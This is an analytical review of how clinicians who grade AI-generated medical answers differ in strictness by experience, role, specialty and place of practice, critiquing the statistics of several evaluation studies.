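Grader A gives three cases 3, 4 and 5. A second grader, who gives them 2, 3 and 4, is one point stricter than A but ranks the cases in the same order. A third, who gives them 5, 2 and 5, has the same average as A, but their marks are uncorrelated.

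Comparing the reliability of a single clinician is fairer. MedHELM's 0.43 is the reliability of two clinicians' *average*, and a standard formula converts it to the reliability of one: 0.43 ÷ (2 - 0.43) = 0.27. The corresponding figure in HealthBench is the agreed difference between cases divided by the sum of that difference and the interaction and momentary variation, which is 23 ÷ (23 + 59), or about 0.28. This figure rises to 0.38 if half of the criterion's share belongs to the physicians.

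The close match between 0.27 and 0.28 is probably luck. The MedHELM comparison included only 20 clinicians and 56 outputs. The 95% interval runs from 0.30 to 0.59 for the average of two clinicians' grades, which converts to between 0.17 and 0.41 for one clinician's. Bedi and colleagues also averaged the results from every pair of clinicians who graded at least two of the same outputs, and an estimate from two outputs is almost worthless on its own.

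Other evidence supports the same conclusion, however. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, clinicians rated advice for patients on qualities such as empathy and actionability, and the reliability of a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.32. One clinician's rating of one reply is therefore weak evidence about that reply, even after correcting for how severely the clinician grades.

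### Severity in other studies

Graders can differ in severity much more than they did in HealthBench. Wong, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation and Performance of Large Language Models in Clinical Infection Control*, asked 16 nurses and doctors in Hong Kong to grade the same 165 AI outputs from 1 to 10 on five qualities. Consistent differences between the evaluators accounted for 29.9% of the variance in marks for conciseness and 47.8% for coherence, and the other qualities fell in between. The infection control scenario accounted for less than 3%.

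A reader could easily miss this from their reliability figures. The ICC for conciseness was 0.82, which they describe as good. But this ICC measures consistency, so it leaves out the 29.9%, and it applies to the average of all 16 evaluators. The same kind of conversion as for MedHELM gives about 0.22 for one evaluator. For coherence, the ICC was 0.41 for the average of all 16 and about 0.04 for one.

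Several things could explain the contrast with HealthBench's 2.4%. A 10-point scale gives graders more room to apply their own standards than a pass/fail choice, and the Hong Kong panel deliberately mixed professions and ranks.

The graders' share of the variance also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. Suppose severity contributes a variance of 1, differences in quality contribute 2, and the remaining noise contributes 1, so that severity's share is 25%. If the investigators add some terrible answers and quality then contributes 8, severity's share falls to 10%, although the graders are as strict or lenient as before. All three models in the Hong Kong study wrote fairly competent advice, which would tend to make the graders' share large.

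Reporting severity in points is therefore more useful. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, had 21 emergency physicians rate one-sentence patient summaries on 5-point scales. The reviewers' severity varied with a standard deviation of about 0.65 to 0.80 points. For comparison, AI-written summaries scored 0.78 points higher for accuracy than physician-written ones.

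Each reviewer rated both summaries for a patient, so the reviewer's strictness mostly cancels out of the difference between the two scores, but it still affects the AI's average accuracy score of 4.18. Because each patient had only one reviewer, the study can't fully show whether a reviewer who gave low marks was strict or happened to receive patients whose histories were hard to summarise.

Medical educators have studied the problem for longer, in examiners who grade trainee doctors much as clinicians grade AI. They call strict examiners hawks and lenient ones doves. In *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (2006), McManus, Thompson and Mollon analysed 142,030 marks from a clinical examination for British physicians. Two examiners watched each encounter and marked it independently, so any difference between their marks had to come from the examiners. Because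 examiners worked with different partners over time, the researchers could place all 1,259 on one scale of severity.

Their model resembles the sum at the start of this section, but it predicts the odds of a mark instead of the mark itself:

log odds of a given mark = candidate's ability - difficulty of the task - height of the mark - examiner's severity

Examiners accounted for 12% of the variance, candidates for 87% and tasks for 1%. These shares leave out interaction and momentary variation, so they are not comparable with the physicians' 2.4% share of total variance in HealthBench. Leaving out the same terms there would raise the physicians' share to about 6%.

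Correcting for examiners' severity would have changed the result for 4.1% of candidates, with 2.6% passing instead of failing and 1.5% failing instead of passing. The effect was small partly because each candidate received 14 marks from ten examiners.

Other assessments have found different proportions, so a percentage for severity from one study can't be applied to another. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* describes a communication skills examination in which examiners' severity accounted for 44% of the variance in scores and students' ability for only 10%. *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* examines how senior doctors rate trainee surgeons. The ratings overlapped enough to separate raters' severity, which accounted for 10.8% of the variance, from their differing opinions of particular trainees, which accounted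 for another 10.4%.

### How 2.4% can shift a panel of three

Even HealthBench's low figure can matter a great deal in a small study. A variance of 0.0043 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.066, so a physician one standard deviation stricter than average passes about 6.6 percentage points fewer cases. Single pass-or-fail judgments vary far more than this, but a study reports an average of many judgments, and averaging reduces the variation between judgments and the variation between physicians at different rates.

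Suppose three physicians drawn at random from a group like HealthBench's each judge the same 200 cases, spread over many criteria. Case-specific disagreement and momentary variation average out over 600 judgments, so they add an error of only about 1.3 points to the panel's pass rate. Severity averages out over only three people, so it adds an error of 6.6 ÷ √3, or about 3.8 points. Severity made up 2.4% of the variance in single judgments, but it makes up nearly 90% of the variance in the panel's error. Grading another 1,000 cases would barely reduce that error, because the same three physicians would grade them.

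If two such panels graded the same cases, their pass rates would differ by more than 5 points over a third of the time. An investigator who gave cardiology replies to one panel and dermatology replies to the other could easily mistake that gap for a difference between the specialties. If all 186 HealthBench physicians graded the cases, the error from graders' severity would be only about half a point.

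The shift could be larger on a single criterion. If half of the share attributed to the criterion in HealthBench actually comes from physicians being strict on some criteria and lenient on others, the error for a panel of three rises from 3.8 points to about 8.

One unusual grader can have a similar effect. McManus and colleagues describe "Examiner X", who took part in an earlier version of the British examination. Only 46.3% of the candidates X helped examine passed, compared with 66.0% of the rest. If one of three graders were that much stricter than the other two, the panel's pass rate would fall by almost 7 percentage points.

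These figures hold only if the three physicians' standards are independent. If all three had learned the same standards in one department, the error from severity would stay at 6.6 points.

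## Do experienced clinicians grade differently from junior ones?

Clinicians with similar years of practice may grade to the same standard. A study may recruit residents because they are easier to find, or consultants because their judgment carries more weight, and either choice could shift every score in one direction. There are good reasons to expect a shift, but some predict higher scores and others lower ones.

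### Why experience could raise or lower a mark

In an invented case, an 80-year-old woman who takes spironolactone for heart failure has a bladder infection. An AI reply to her doctor recommends three days of trimethoprim, a common antibiotic, and explains clearly how it works. Both drugs raise blood potassium, and together they can raise it enough to stop the heart.

A senior physician who has seen this happen will fail the reply, but a resident who hasn't may pass it because trimethoprim is a standard treatment for bladder infections. Fluent writing makes that mistake more likely, since a reader who can't check a claim may judge it by how confident it sounds.

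Experience can also make a grader more generous. Suppose an AI reply explains how trimethoprim works but never mentions asking about allergies. A senior clinician who asks every patient about allergies may hardly notice the omission, while a resident takes off a mark for it. But the resident may also give more credit for the explanation, which the senior clinician doesn't need.

Senior and junior clinicians may also have different answers in mind when they grade. A senior clinician who knows that many local infections resist trimethoprim will want another antibiotic, while a resident may want whatever the guideline lists first. The grader whose own answer is closer to the AI's will tend to give the higher mark.

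These effects can cancel out. If seniors take off a point for errors that juniors miss, and juniors take off a point for omissions that seniors forgive, the two groups can have the same average grade while disagreeing about many replies.

### Seniors gave GPT-4 higher marks

Lahat, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Generative Pretrained Transformers (GPT) in Clinical Decision-Making*, recruited four senior physicians and four final-year residents. Both groups graded the same answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 176 questions on emergency medicine, internal medicine and medical ethics. The seniors' average marks, on a scale from 1 to 5, were higher on every item:

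| Item | GPT-4, residents | GPT-4, seniors | GPT-3.5, residents | GPT-3.5, seniors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Relevance | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Clarity | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Help with decisions | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Completeness | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

Lahat and colleagues suggest that the seniors gave higher marks because of their wider experience, knowledge of guidelines and skill in critical analysis. But more critical readers should find more faults and give lower marks. It seems more plausible that the seniors forgave omissions, since the gaps between senior and junior marks for GPT-4 were widest in completeness and help with decisions. Yet the gap in completeness was narrower for GPT-3.5, whose answers left out more. It should have been wider if forgiving omissions were the main reason.

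The groups were also close in experience. The seniors had finished their residencies only two to four years earlier, so the difference in grading may come more from the particular people in each group than from their experience.

### When hundreds of marks come from eight people

Lahat and colleagues report P < .001 for every gap in the table. They used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the marks together and checks whether one group's marks tend to be higher. The test assumes the marks are independent, but a strict physician's marks will tend to be low together. If every physician graded every answer, each group's 704 marks per item for each model came from only four people, who gave 176 each.

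Suppose seniority has no effect. Seven of the eight physicians give an average of 4.5, and the eighth, a resident, gives an average of 2.9. The residents' average is then 4.1, which is 0.4 below the seniors', the same as the gap in GPT-4's accuracy. This difference would be highly significant on a Mann-Whitney test. If the strict physician had been a senior, the same test would have wrongly suggested that seniors are stricter. Having the same eight physicians grade another 1,000 answers would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

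The model that splits a score into severity and other parts shows why. When two groups grade the same answers, chance variation in the gap between their averages is roughly:

variance of the gap = severity variance × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) + remaining variance × (1/*N*₁ + 1/*N*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of graders in the two groups, and *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of marks. Suppose severity has a standard deviation of 0.4 points and all other variation has a standard deviation of 0.7. With four graders and 704 marks in each group, the first term is 0.08 and the second is 0.0014. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from which physicians took part, and the Mann-Whitney test does not account for this source. Two groups of four with no underlying difference would still differ by at least 0.4 points about 16% of the time. The 0.4 is a guess, but it is lower than the 0.65 to 0.80 that Golchini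 and colleagues found among emergency physicians.

A safer test would count each physician once. There are 70 ways to choose four seniors from eight physicians, all equally likely if seniority made no difference. The seniors would have the four highest averages in only one of these and the four lowest in only one other. The smallest possible two-sided p-value from ranking four physicians against four is therefore 2/70, or 0.029, so a result of P < .001 can't come from such a test.

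The consistency across five items adds little evidence either, because a physician who is strict about accuracy is likely to be strict about clarity too. Lahat and colleagues may have found a real effect of seniority, but one or two unusual residents could have produced the same results.

*Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (Brooks, Blankson and colleagues, 2026) also mistakenly treated repeated rankings by the same physicians as independent, though it did not test for differences by experience.

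### Consultants and trainees grading hip cases

A study with more graders found a larger gap. *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment* (Long, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested Hip-Agent, an AI system that diagnoses hip disease and suggests treatment. Five consultants, each with more than 15 years' experience, and ten residents and fellows all rated its output for the same 74 cases. The consultants gave an average of 4.39 out of 5 for diagnostic precision, and the trainees gave 3.51. The gaps were slightly larger for reading imaging findings (4.52 against 3.61) and for the logic of the treatment plan (4.20 against 3.28).

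On these figures, the trainees were stricter than the consultants, because they gave lower marks. Long and colleagues mistakenly describe the result as consistent with the consultants "applying more stringent quality criteria".

A better explanation may be that the physicians graded Hip-Agent's output against their own diagnoses, which they had made before seeing it. Consultants' diagnoses were correct 94.6% of the time, trainees' 73.5% and Hip-Agent's 85.1%. A trainee who had misdiagnosed a case might well mark Hip-Agent down for a correct diagnosis.

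This probably explains only part of the gap. If the physicians' mistakes were unrelated to Hip-Agent's, a consultant and Hip-Agent would both be right in about 80% of cases, and a trainee and Hip-Agent in about 63%. Even if every mismatch lowered the mark from 5 to 1, the groups would differ by only about 0.7 points, less than the actual gap of 0.88. The trainees were also less confident in their own diagnoses (75% against 92%), which may have made them reluctant to give top marks. General leniency among the consultants is a less likely explanation, because both groups gave the output's format an average of 4.60.

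Long and colleagues did not test whether the gap could be due to chance, but their figures allow a rough check. Even in the worst case, where all the variation in marks within each group came from some graders being harsher than others, the gap in diagnostic precision would be nearly three times its standard error, so a few unusual graders are unlikely to have caused it. This check depends on the published standard deviations, and at least one of them looks odd. The consultants' marks on imaging findings average 4.52, and whole-number marks with that average must have a standard deviation of at least 0.50, but the paper gives 0.34.

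Even if the gap is real, seniority may not be the cause. The consultants specialised in hip disease, while the trainees were in general orthopaedic training, so the groups differed in specialist knowledge as well as years of practice.

As in the Hong Kong study, the reliability figures don't show the gap between the two groups. Long and colleagues report an ICC of 0.82 for diagnostic precision and call agreement good to excellent. But the difference between the groups accounts for about 36% of the variance in those marks, so the absolute agreement ICC for a single grader can't be higher than 0.64, and the 0.82 must be for the average of all 15 graders.

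### Juniors who were more generous

The direction reversed in a radiology study, though only for one of two models. In *Supporting Radiology Resident Education and Clinical Decision-Making With Large Language Models* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), seven residents graded answers by ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to the same 27 questions. The four juniors were in their second year and the three "seniors" were in their third or fifth, so nobody on the panel had finished training.

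The juniors gave ChatGPT-o1 an average of 3.81 out of 5 and the seniors gave it 3.63 (P = .02). The widest gap reported was for the structure of its answers, 4.00 against 3.57. Their scores did not differ significantly for DeepSeek-R1, or for the two models combined (4.15 against 4.08).

Eminovic and colleagues suggest that the senior clinicians knew the typical pitfalls better and judged ChatGPT-o1's weaker answers more critically. This is plausible, because being better at finding faults only affects the grade when an answer has faults. But DeepSeek-R1's high average of 4.51 also left less room for graders to differ.

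The evidence that senior and junior residents grade differently is weak. Seven residents can be split into groups of three and four in 35 ways, so a two-sided test that ranks them by average mark cannot give a p-value below 2/35, or 0.057. The reported P = .02 comes from averaging the marks within each group before testing, which hides the differences between individual residents. Eminovic and colleagues checked their comparison of the two AI models with a statistical model that allowed for each grader's severity, but they did not do this for the comparison by seniority.

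Two other studies compared graders by experience but were even less able to isolate its effect. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, asked three physicians with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience to compare ChatGPT's answers to 70 real questions about drug treatment with answers from a hospital's drug information service. All three preferred the hospital's answers and found factual errors more often in ChatGPT's. The least and most experienced physicians also rated the hospital's answers higher on quality of language, while the physician with 4 years of experience showed no significant preference, so the ratings did not rise or fall steadily with experience. But there was only one physician at each level, and the most experienced was also the only specialist in clinical pharmacology.

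In Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026), *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, ten psychiatrists chose between an answer from ChatGPT and one from MIND, a system the researchers had built, for each of 38 questions about an antidepressant. ChatGPT's answers averaged 45 words and MIND's averaged 84. The psychiatrists rated MIND's answers as complete more often than ChatGPT's.

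| Experience since certification | Psychiatrists | Chose ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 years | 4 | 71.7% |
| 5 to 9 years | 4 | 49.3% |
| 10 years or more | 2 | 46.1% |

This is some evidence against the idea that juniors give higher grades to fuller explanations. ChatGPT-o1 was also the terser model in the radiology study, and juniors again liked it more than seniors did. Hish and colleagues suggest that older psychiatrists prefer more detail, or that younger ones are more used to ChatGPT's style. They acknowledge that they had too few psychiatrists to measure the effect of experience.

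### PDSQI-9 found no difference, but could hardly have found one

The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9) is a rubric for AI summaries of a patient's earlier clinical notes. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes how a team of nine, including physicians, software developers and data scientists, adapted it in three rounds from an established instrument for physician-written notes. They first identified where language models tend to fail, dropped two items that overlapped with others, and added items on citations and stigmatising language. They then wrote detailed scoring instructions. Finally, three senior physicians tested the rubric until they agreed on every definition. The nine items cover whether a summary is accurate, cited, comprehensible, organised, succinct, synthesised, thorough, useful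 and free of stigmatising language.

To validate it, the team had three models write summaries and told them to make mistakes in some. Five junior physicians, with one to five years of postgraduate experience, and two seniors, with at least ten, attended a live training session with three worked examples. They then practised and checked that they agreed before grading the full set.

The juniors' and seniors' scores on 48 summaries did not differ significantly (p = 0.187). The developers conclude that the instrument is reliable across levels of experience, but a non-significant result doesn't show that two groups grade alike. They don't estimate how large the difference was or could have been. With five juniors and two seniors, a rank test comparing the physicians could not give a p-value below 2/21, or 0.095, even if both seniors were far stricter than every junior.

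The reliability figures for the five juniors are more encouraging. Their ICC of 0.867 excludes differences in severity and applies to the average of all five graders' scores. The equivalent for a single grader is about 0.57. Krippendorff's alpha, which counts differences in severity as disagreement, was almost the same at 0.575. It should have been clearly lower if the juniors had differed much in severity. Training may have aligned their standards, although the deliberately bad summaries also made severity a smaller share of the variance.

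### ClinConsensus and its two cohorts

Zheng and colleagues made by far the largest comparison. To check the grading of ClinConsensus, they used one cohort of 90 physicians, 80 of them residents, and another of 45, all attending physicians or more senior. Each cohort judged the same 2,750 AI responses, making 82,500 yes-or-no decisions. The mostly junior cohort marked 51.0% of the criteria as met and the senior cohort 54.3%, a difference of about one criterion in each 30-item rubric.

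With this many graders, differences in individual strictness affect the gap between cohorts much less. If these physicians varied in strictness as much as HealthBench's and shared the work evenly, the gap between two randomly chosen cohorts of this size would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, so a gap of 3.3 points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

But the work was shared unevenly. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, ten physicians in the junior cohort graded the 250 responses, compared with only four in the senior cohort. Zheng and colleagues do not attribute the gap to seniority. They also organised the cohorts separately, so differences in instructions or quality checks could have caused it.

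Agreement between residents and attending physicians, measured by macro-F1, ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the model. Macro-F1 averages how well the two cohorts' decisions match on "met" and "not met", and equals 1 for a perfect match. Many disagreements concerned advice that a response implied but did not state. In one case, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness and had nearly fainted. Claude Opus 4.6 gave sensible general advice, but the physicians differed over whether it satisfied criteria asking for specific emergency thresholds and instructions for home care. Macro-F1 for that response was only 0.253. An attending physician who mentally fills in missing steps might accept such advice more readily, but the published analysis does not show which cohort did so. It also doesn't compare physicians within a cohort, so residents may disagree with each other as much as they do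 with attending physicians.

### Do structured rubrics narrow the gap?

All five studies that compared scores between groups of graders gave the graders some structure, but the kind of structure differed. The last column below is the gap in scores divided by the full range of the scale, which is four points on a 1-to-5 scale.

| Study | Senior and junior graders | Help for graders | Higher marks from | Gap |
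|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | 5 and 10 | Orientation session, description of each mark | Seniors | 22–23% |
| Lahat and colleagues | 4 and 4 | Grading guide, description of each mark | Seniors | 5–15% |
| Eminovic and colleagues | 3 and 4 | Reference answers | Juniors, for one model | 4.5% for that model |
| Zheng and colleagues | 45 and 90, in mixed cohorts | 30 yes-or-no criteria per case | Mostly senior cohort | 3% |
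| PDSQI-9 validation | 2 and 5 | Live training, worked examples, original notes | No clear difference | Not reported |

The largest gaps occurred where graders had descriptions of what each mark meant but no medical content to compare the answer with. Lahat and colleagues, for instance, defined a 4 for accuracy as "largely accurate with minor errors or omissions". A grader can use that definition to score an error after finding it, but it won't help a resident notice that trimethoprim and spironolactone are dangerous together. A reference answer that mentions potassium would help, as would a criterion requiring a warning about it. For summaries, the original notes contain most of what a grader needs to check the facts, so experience should matter less.

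The pattern fits that explanation, but five studies can't establish it. The radiology seniors were only a year or more ahead of the juniors, while the hip consultants were more than a decade ahead of the trainees, so the grading gap would probably have been smaller in radiology whatever the rubric. The tasks and the quality of the answers also differed. No team randomly assigned juniors and seniors to grade the same answers with or without a reference answer, which would have separated the rubric's effect from the panel's.

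A rubric can also narrow the gap between senior and junior clinicians' grades by preventing seniors from using what they know. For example, no criterion in the rubric for the gout reply covered the drug interaction.

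## Do clinical role, specialty and place of practice change the grade?

Two clinicians with the same experience can want different things from a text because they do different jobs. In a hypothetical case, a man who has had prostate cancer messages his hospital to say that his back has ached for two weeks and his legs felt weak this morning. An AI drafts a reply: "This could be serious. You need an MRI scan of your spine today." The urgency is right, because cancer that spreads to the spine can press on the spinal cord and cause permanent paralysis.

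An oncologist may therefore pass the draft. A nurse may fail it because it promises a scan that only a physician can order. The patient may find it incomplete because it doesn't tell him where to go. A specialist in spinal tumours may want it to mention a scan of the whole spine, in case the cancer is pressing on the cord in more than one place. A family doctor may not notice that omission. A doctor in a town without a scanner may object that the man should go straight to a hospital that can treat him.

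All of them could defend their grades. If a study draws its panel from only one of these groups, the scores will partly reflect that group's responsibilities.

### Nurses and physicians

Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages*, asked staff at the Mayo Clinic whether they could answer 158 messages from patients with prostate cancer. Two physicians could answer all of them, but nurses said they would have to refer 90 (57%) to a clinician. The nurses did not grade any replies, but a nurse grading a confident AI reply to one of those 90 messages might reasonably want it to say that a physician will follow up.

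Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians grade the same AI-drafted replies to 51 patient messages. The graders were one senior physician, three residents or fellows, one advanced practice provider (a role such as nurse practitioner) and one nurse. Graders in every role thought drafts from two systems run by the hospital needed less editing than drafts from Epic, which supplies the hospital's records software.

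But the nurse often commented that someone should discuss a reply with the treating physician before sending it, and rated the messages as more difficult than the other graders did. The nurse and the senior physician had each practised for 12 years, so length of experience does not explain the difference between them. But there was only one person in each of those roles, so the difference could come from personal caution rather than role.

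In Colorado, nurses were more enthusiastic than other clinicians about AI-drafted replies to patient messages. In *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*, English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024) surveyed staff at nine clinics after they had tried the drafts. Eight of 12 nurses (67%) agreed that the drafts carried minimal risk of giving incorrect information, compared with 12 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians (28%). Nine of the nurses also said they could handle more messages without forwarding them, a benefit that matters less to the physicians who receive the forwarded messages.

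The survey asked for opinions of the tool, not grades for particular replies. English and colleagues also point out that physicians probably received the more complex messages, which are harder for an AI to answer. The material therefore differed by role, as it did with OMNI's separate professional panels. Even a larger study may include few nurses or pharmacists. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes one with about 160 staff, of whom 14 were nurses and 8 were pharmacists.

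### Patients and clinicians

Patients can judge whether they understand a reply and would know what to do next, but they usually can't check its facts. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three specialist physicians and three patients each rated answers to 263 questions about inflammatory bowel disease, which includes Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. Each question had one answer from ChatGPT and one from a Chinese book written mainly by doctors.

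Neither the physicians nor the patients saw a clear difference in overall quality, and both groups found ChatGPT's answers more complete. The physicians rated the doctors' answers as more accurate (P = .02), while the patients rated ChatGPT's as slightly more accurate (P < .001). These opposite ratings cancelled out in the combined averages, which were 4.12 out of 5 for ChatGPT and 4.11 for the doctors.

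The physicians may have noticed errors that the patients could not, but the evidence for this is weak. Yan and colleagues treated another result, with P = .03, as non-significant because they had run many tests, and by that standard the physicians' preference is also doubtful. They did not check how consistently each group graded, so one unusual patient could account for much of the patients' preference. They also chose patients who had not read the book but reported no such condition for the physicians, who may have recognised its answers.

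The empathy result is harder to interpret. The researchers write that patients found the doctors' answers more empathetic, while physicians saw no difference. Yet across all six graders, ChatGPT averaged 4.06 and the doctors 3.99. If physicians saw almost no difference, those averages imply that patients preferred ChatGPT, so either the averages or the stated direction must be wrong.

A clinician's knowledge should matter most when an answer could do harm. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), 64 patients and 15 physicians graded answers to 100 questions from a German health website. The physicians flagged 16 of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful and rated them less useful than the rest (3.93 against 4.59 out of 5). The patients rated the flagged answers as highly as the others.

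Armbruster and colleagues find it alarming that patients could not recognise the danger. Spotting some of it did take specialist knowledge, such as knowing that gallstones larger than 3 cm carry a higher risk of cancer. But three physicians judged each answer, and in 15 of the 16 cases only one flagged a danger. The other two either missed it or didn't think there was any. The physicians who flagged the answers also supplied some of the usefulness scores, which makes a gap in their ratings almost inevitable.

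Lay people and professionals agreed more closely in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated answers to questions from an online counselling forum. Both groups generally rated AI answers higher than therapists' answers for qualities such as clarity, encouragement and respect. There were too few therapists to model what influenced their ratings, and the researchers did not test whether the AI's lead was larger in one group.

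Therapists also had few chances to use their expertise in this task. The researchers had already checked the answers to exclude harmful content, and only one of the therapists' six rating items was about whether an answer was professionally acceptable. The ratings also missed reservations that appeared in responses to a separate question, where only about a quarter of the therapists said they would recommend AI to patients even for general information about mental health.

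Lay readers gave higher marks than clinicians in Han, Barnes and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*. Ten parents of children with heart disease and eight paediatric cardiologists read AI summaries of intensive care notes. The parents' average score for helpfulness was 3.29 out of 4, and the cardiologists' was 2.97. But the parents rated how helpful they would find a summary themselves, while the cardiologists guessed how helpful a family would find it, so the cardiologists may just have misjudged what parents want.

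Hata, Oami and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Commercially Available Large Language Models to Generate Information Leaflets*, also found that physicians graded leaflets about the after-effects of intensive care slightly lower than non-medical graders did. Only two of the ten graders had no medical background, so this is very weak evidence.

### Specialists and outsiders

A specialist might give a lower mark after recognising a subtle error, or a higher one after recognising that a claim unfamiliar to non-specialists is correct.

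Specialising in the disease seems to have raised the marks graders gave in De Cristofaro, Zorzi and colleagues (2025), *When AI speaks like a specialist*. Six gastroenterologists who specialised in inflammatory bowel disease and six who did not rated answers that ChatGPT and specialists had written to 25 patients' questions. The specialist graders gave an average of 4.32 out of 5, and the others gave 3.95. The gap was widest for reliability (4.05 against 3.40) and narrowest for ease of understanding (4.50 against 4.21), as one would expect if non-specialists gave middling marks to claims they could not verify.

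De Cristofaro and colleagues say in their discussion that specialists were more critical and that non-specialists often gave higher scores, but their own figures contradict this. Like the test Lahat and colleagues used, the test behind their result of P < .001 also wrongly treats repeated marks by one physician as independent, so a few strict or lenient graders could have produced the gap.

Asking graders which of two answers they prefer avoids the problem of severity, because a strict grader still has to choose one. Fujiki, Kodera and colleagues (2026) did this in *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, using 71 questions about cardiac amyloidosis, a buildup of abnormal protein in the heart. For each question, graders chose between a cardiologist's answer and one from AmyloGPT, a chatbot that draws on a Japanese guideline. Ten non-specialist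 physicians chose the chatbot's answer 81.1% of the time, and three other cardiologists chose it 83.6% of the time.

Individuals differed far more than the groups did. The cardiologists chose the chatbot between 83.1% and 84.5% of the time, while the non-specialists ranged from 31.0% to 97.2%. The other nine non-specialists averaged 86.7%, higher than the cardiologists, so the grader at 31.0% determined which group appeared to like the chatbot more.

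Armbruster and colleagues found no significant difference in physicians' ratings of ChatGPT between five specialties: trauma surgery, general surgery, otolaryngology, paediatrics and internal medicine. But the three physicians from each specialty graded only the answers to the 20 questions in their own field, so the study cannot show how physicians from another specialty would have graded the same answers.

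Suppose specialists notice faults that outsiders miss, and so give answers in their own field an average of 4.5 where outsiders would give 4.9. If this happened in all five specialties, the study would show no difference between them, even though specialist knowledge had lowered every average by 0.4 points. Researchers could detect this effect only if surgeons graded some of the paediatric answers and paediatricians graded some of the surgical ones.

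Three graders per field could also easily miss a real difference between fields, and their experience differed, averaging 23 years for the internists and 5 for the paediatricians. The patients' grades allow a better comparison because each set of questions they graded included two from every specialty. Those grades showed no difference between fields in usefulness or empathy either, though the patients could not judge whether the answers were correct.

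Differences between experts are just as hard to interpret when the experts grade different questions. In *Evaluating the role of large language models in supporting patient education* (Einspänner, Schwab and colleagues, 2025), medical physicists gave higher marks to AI answers about technical matters, such as radiation dose, than radiologists gave to answers about medical ones. The physicists may have been more lenient, or the AI may have been better at the technical questions, many of which have the same answer for every patient. HealthBench's much larger panel does not resolve this, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty.

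### How place changes the right answer

Good advice depends on which drugs are available, who may prescribe them, where patients can be referred and what equipment is nearby. In England, for example, pharmacists can supply antibiotics to many women with a simple bladder infection without a doctor's prescription. "Ask your pharmacist for treatment" is useful advice there, but not where only a doctor can prescribe the drug. Differences between countries also explain many of the changes Hisada and colleagues made when they adapted HealthBench for Japan.

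Fujiki and colleagues came across a similar problem when they asked AmyloGPT about vutrisiran, a drug for amyloidosis. Its answer implied that the drug was not yet approved for the form of the disease that affects the heart. They present this as an error because the drug's label includes that form in some regions. A grader in a region without that approval might have marked the same statement correct.

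It is less clear how often graders in different places disagree about the same text. Brooks and colleagues surveyed 52 physicians, each of whom saw three questions from the website Reddit. For each question they ranked an answer from GPT-4, one from Meta AI and one from a physician, with 1 for the best and 3 for the worst. The overall averages were 1.63 for GPT-4, 1.83 for Meta AI and 2.53 for the physicians' answers. GPT-4's average varied somewhat between groups:

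| Group | Physicians | GPT-4's average rank |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 25 | 1.55 |
| Africa | 13 | 1.59 |
| Asia | 8 | 1.91 |
| Under 5 years in practice | 28 | 1.58 |
| 10 to 15 years in practice | 6 | 1.56 |

Every region and experience group ranked the physicians' answers last. Even the nine physicians with more than 15 years in practice gave AI answers an average rank of 1.75 and physicians' answers 2.62.

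Brooks and colleagues sensibly did not run formal tests on such small groups. The gap between North America and Asia is only about twice its standard error, even if every ranking counts as independent. Europe and the Americas outside North America had one respondent each, and their reported averages are also unreliable. The paper gives Meta AI's average rank in Europe as 1.33 in the abstract and 1.67 in the main text. The abstract also gives Meta AI an average of 1.75 in the Americas, but the respondent there ranked answers to three questions, and three whole numbers can't average 1.75.

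Rankings also don't show how strictly physicians grade. Every physician must rank the three answers 1, 2 and 3, so the average ranks from Africa and North America could match even if physicians in Africa thought all three answers were dangerous and physicians in North America thought all three were excellent. Continent is also a crude measure of place. A teaching hospital in Lagos and a rural clinic in Malawi both count as Africa, so the close match between Africa and North America is weak evidence about whether physicians in rich and poor settings grade alike.

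Differences between hospitals are also hard to measure with small panels. Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2024) recruited 16 primary care physicians in New York for *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*. Seven worked mainly at NYU Langone Health (an academic centre), five at Bellevue (a public hospital) and two at a veterans' hospital. These groups are too small to show whether physicians at one hospital grade more strictly than those at another, especially as 157 of the 243 pairs of messages and replies had only one reviewer.

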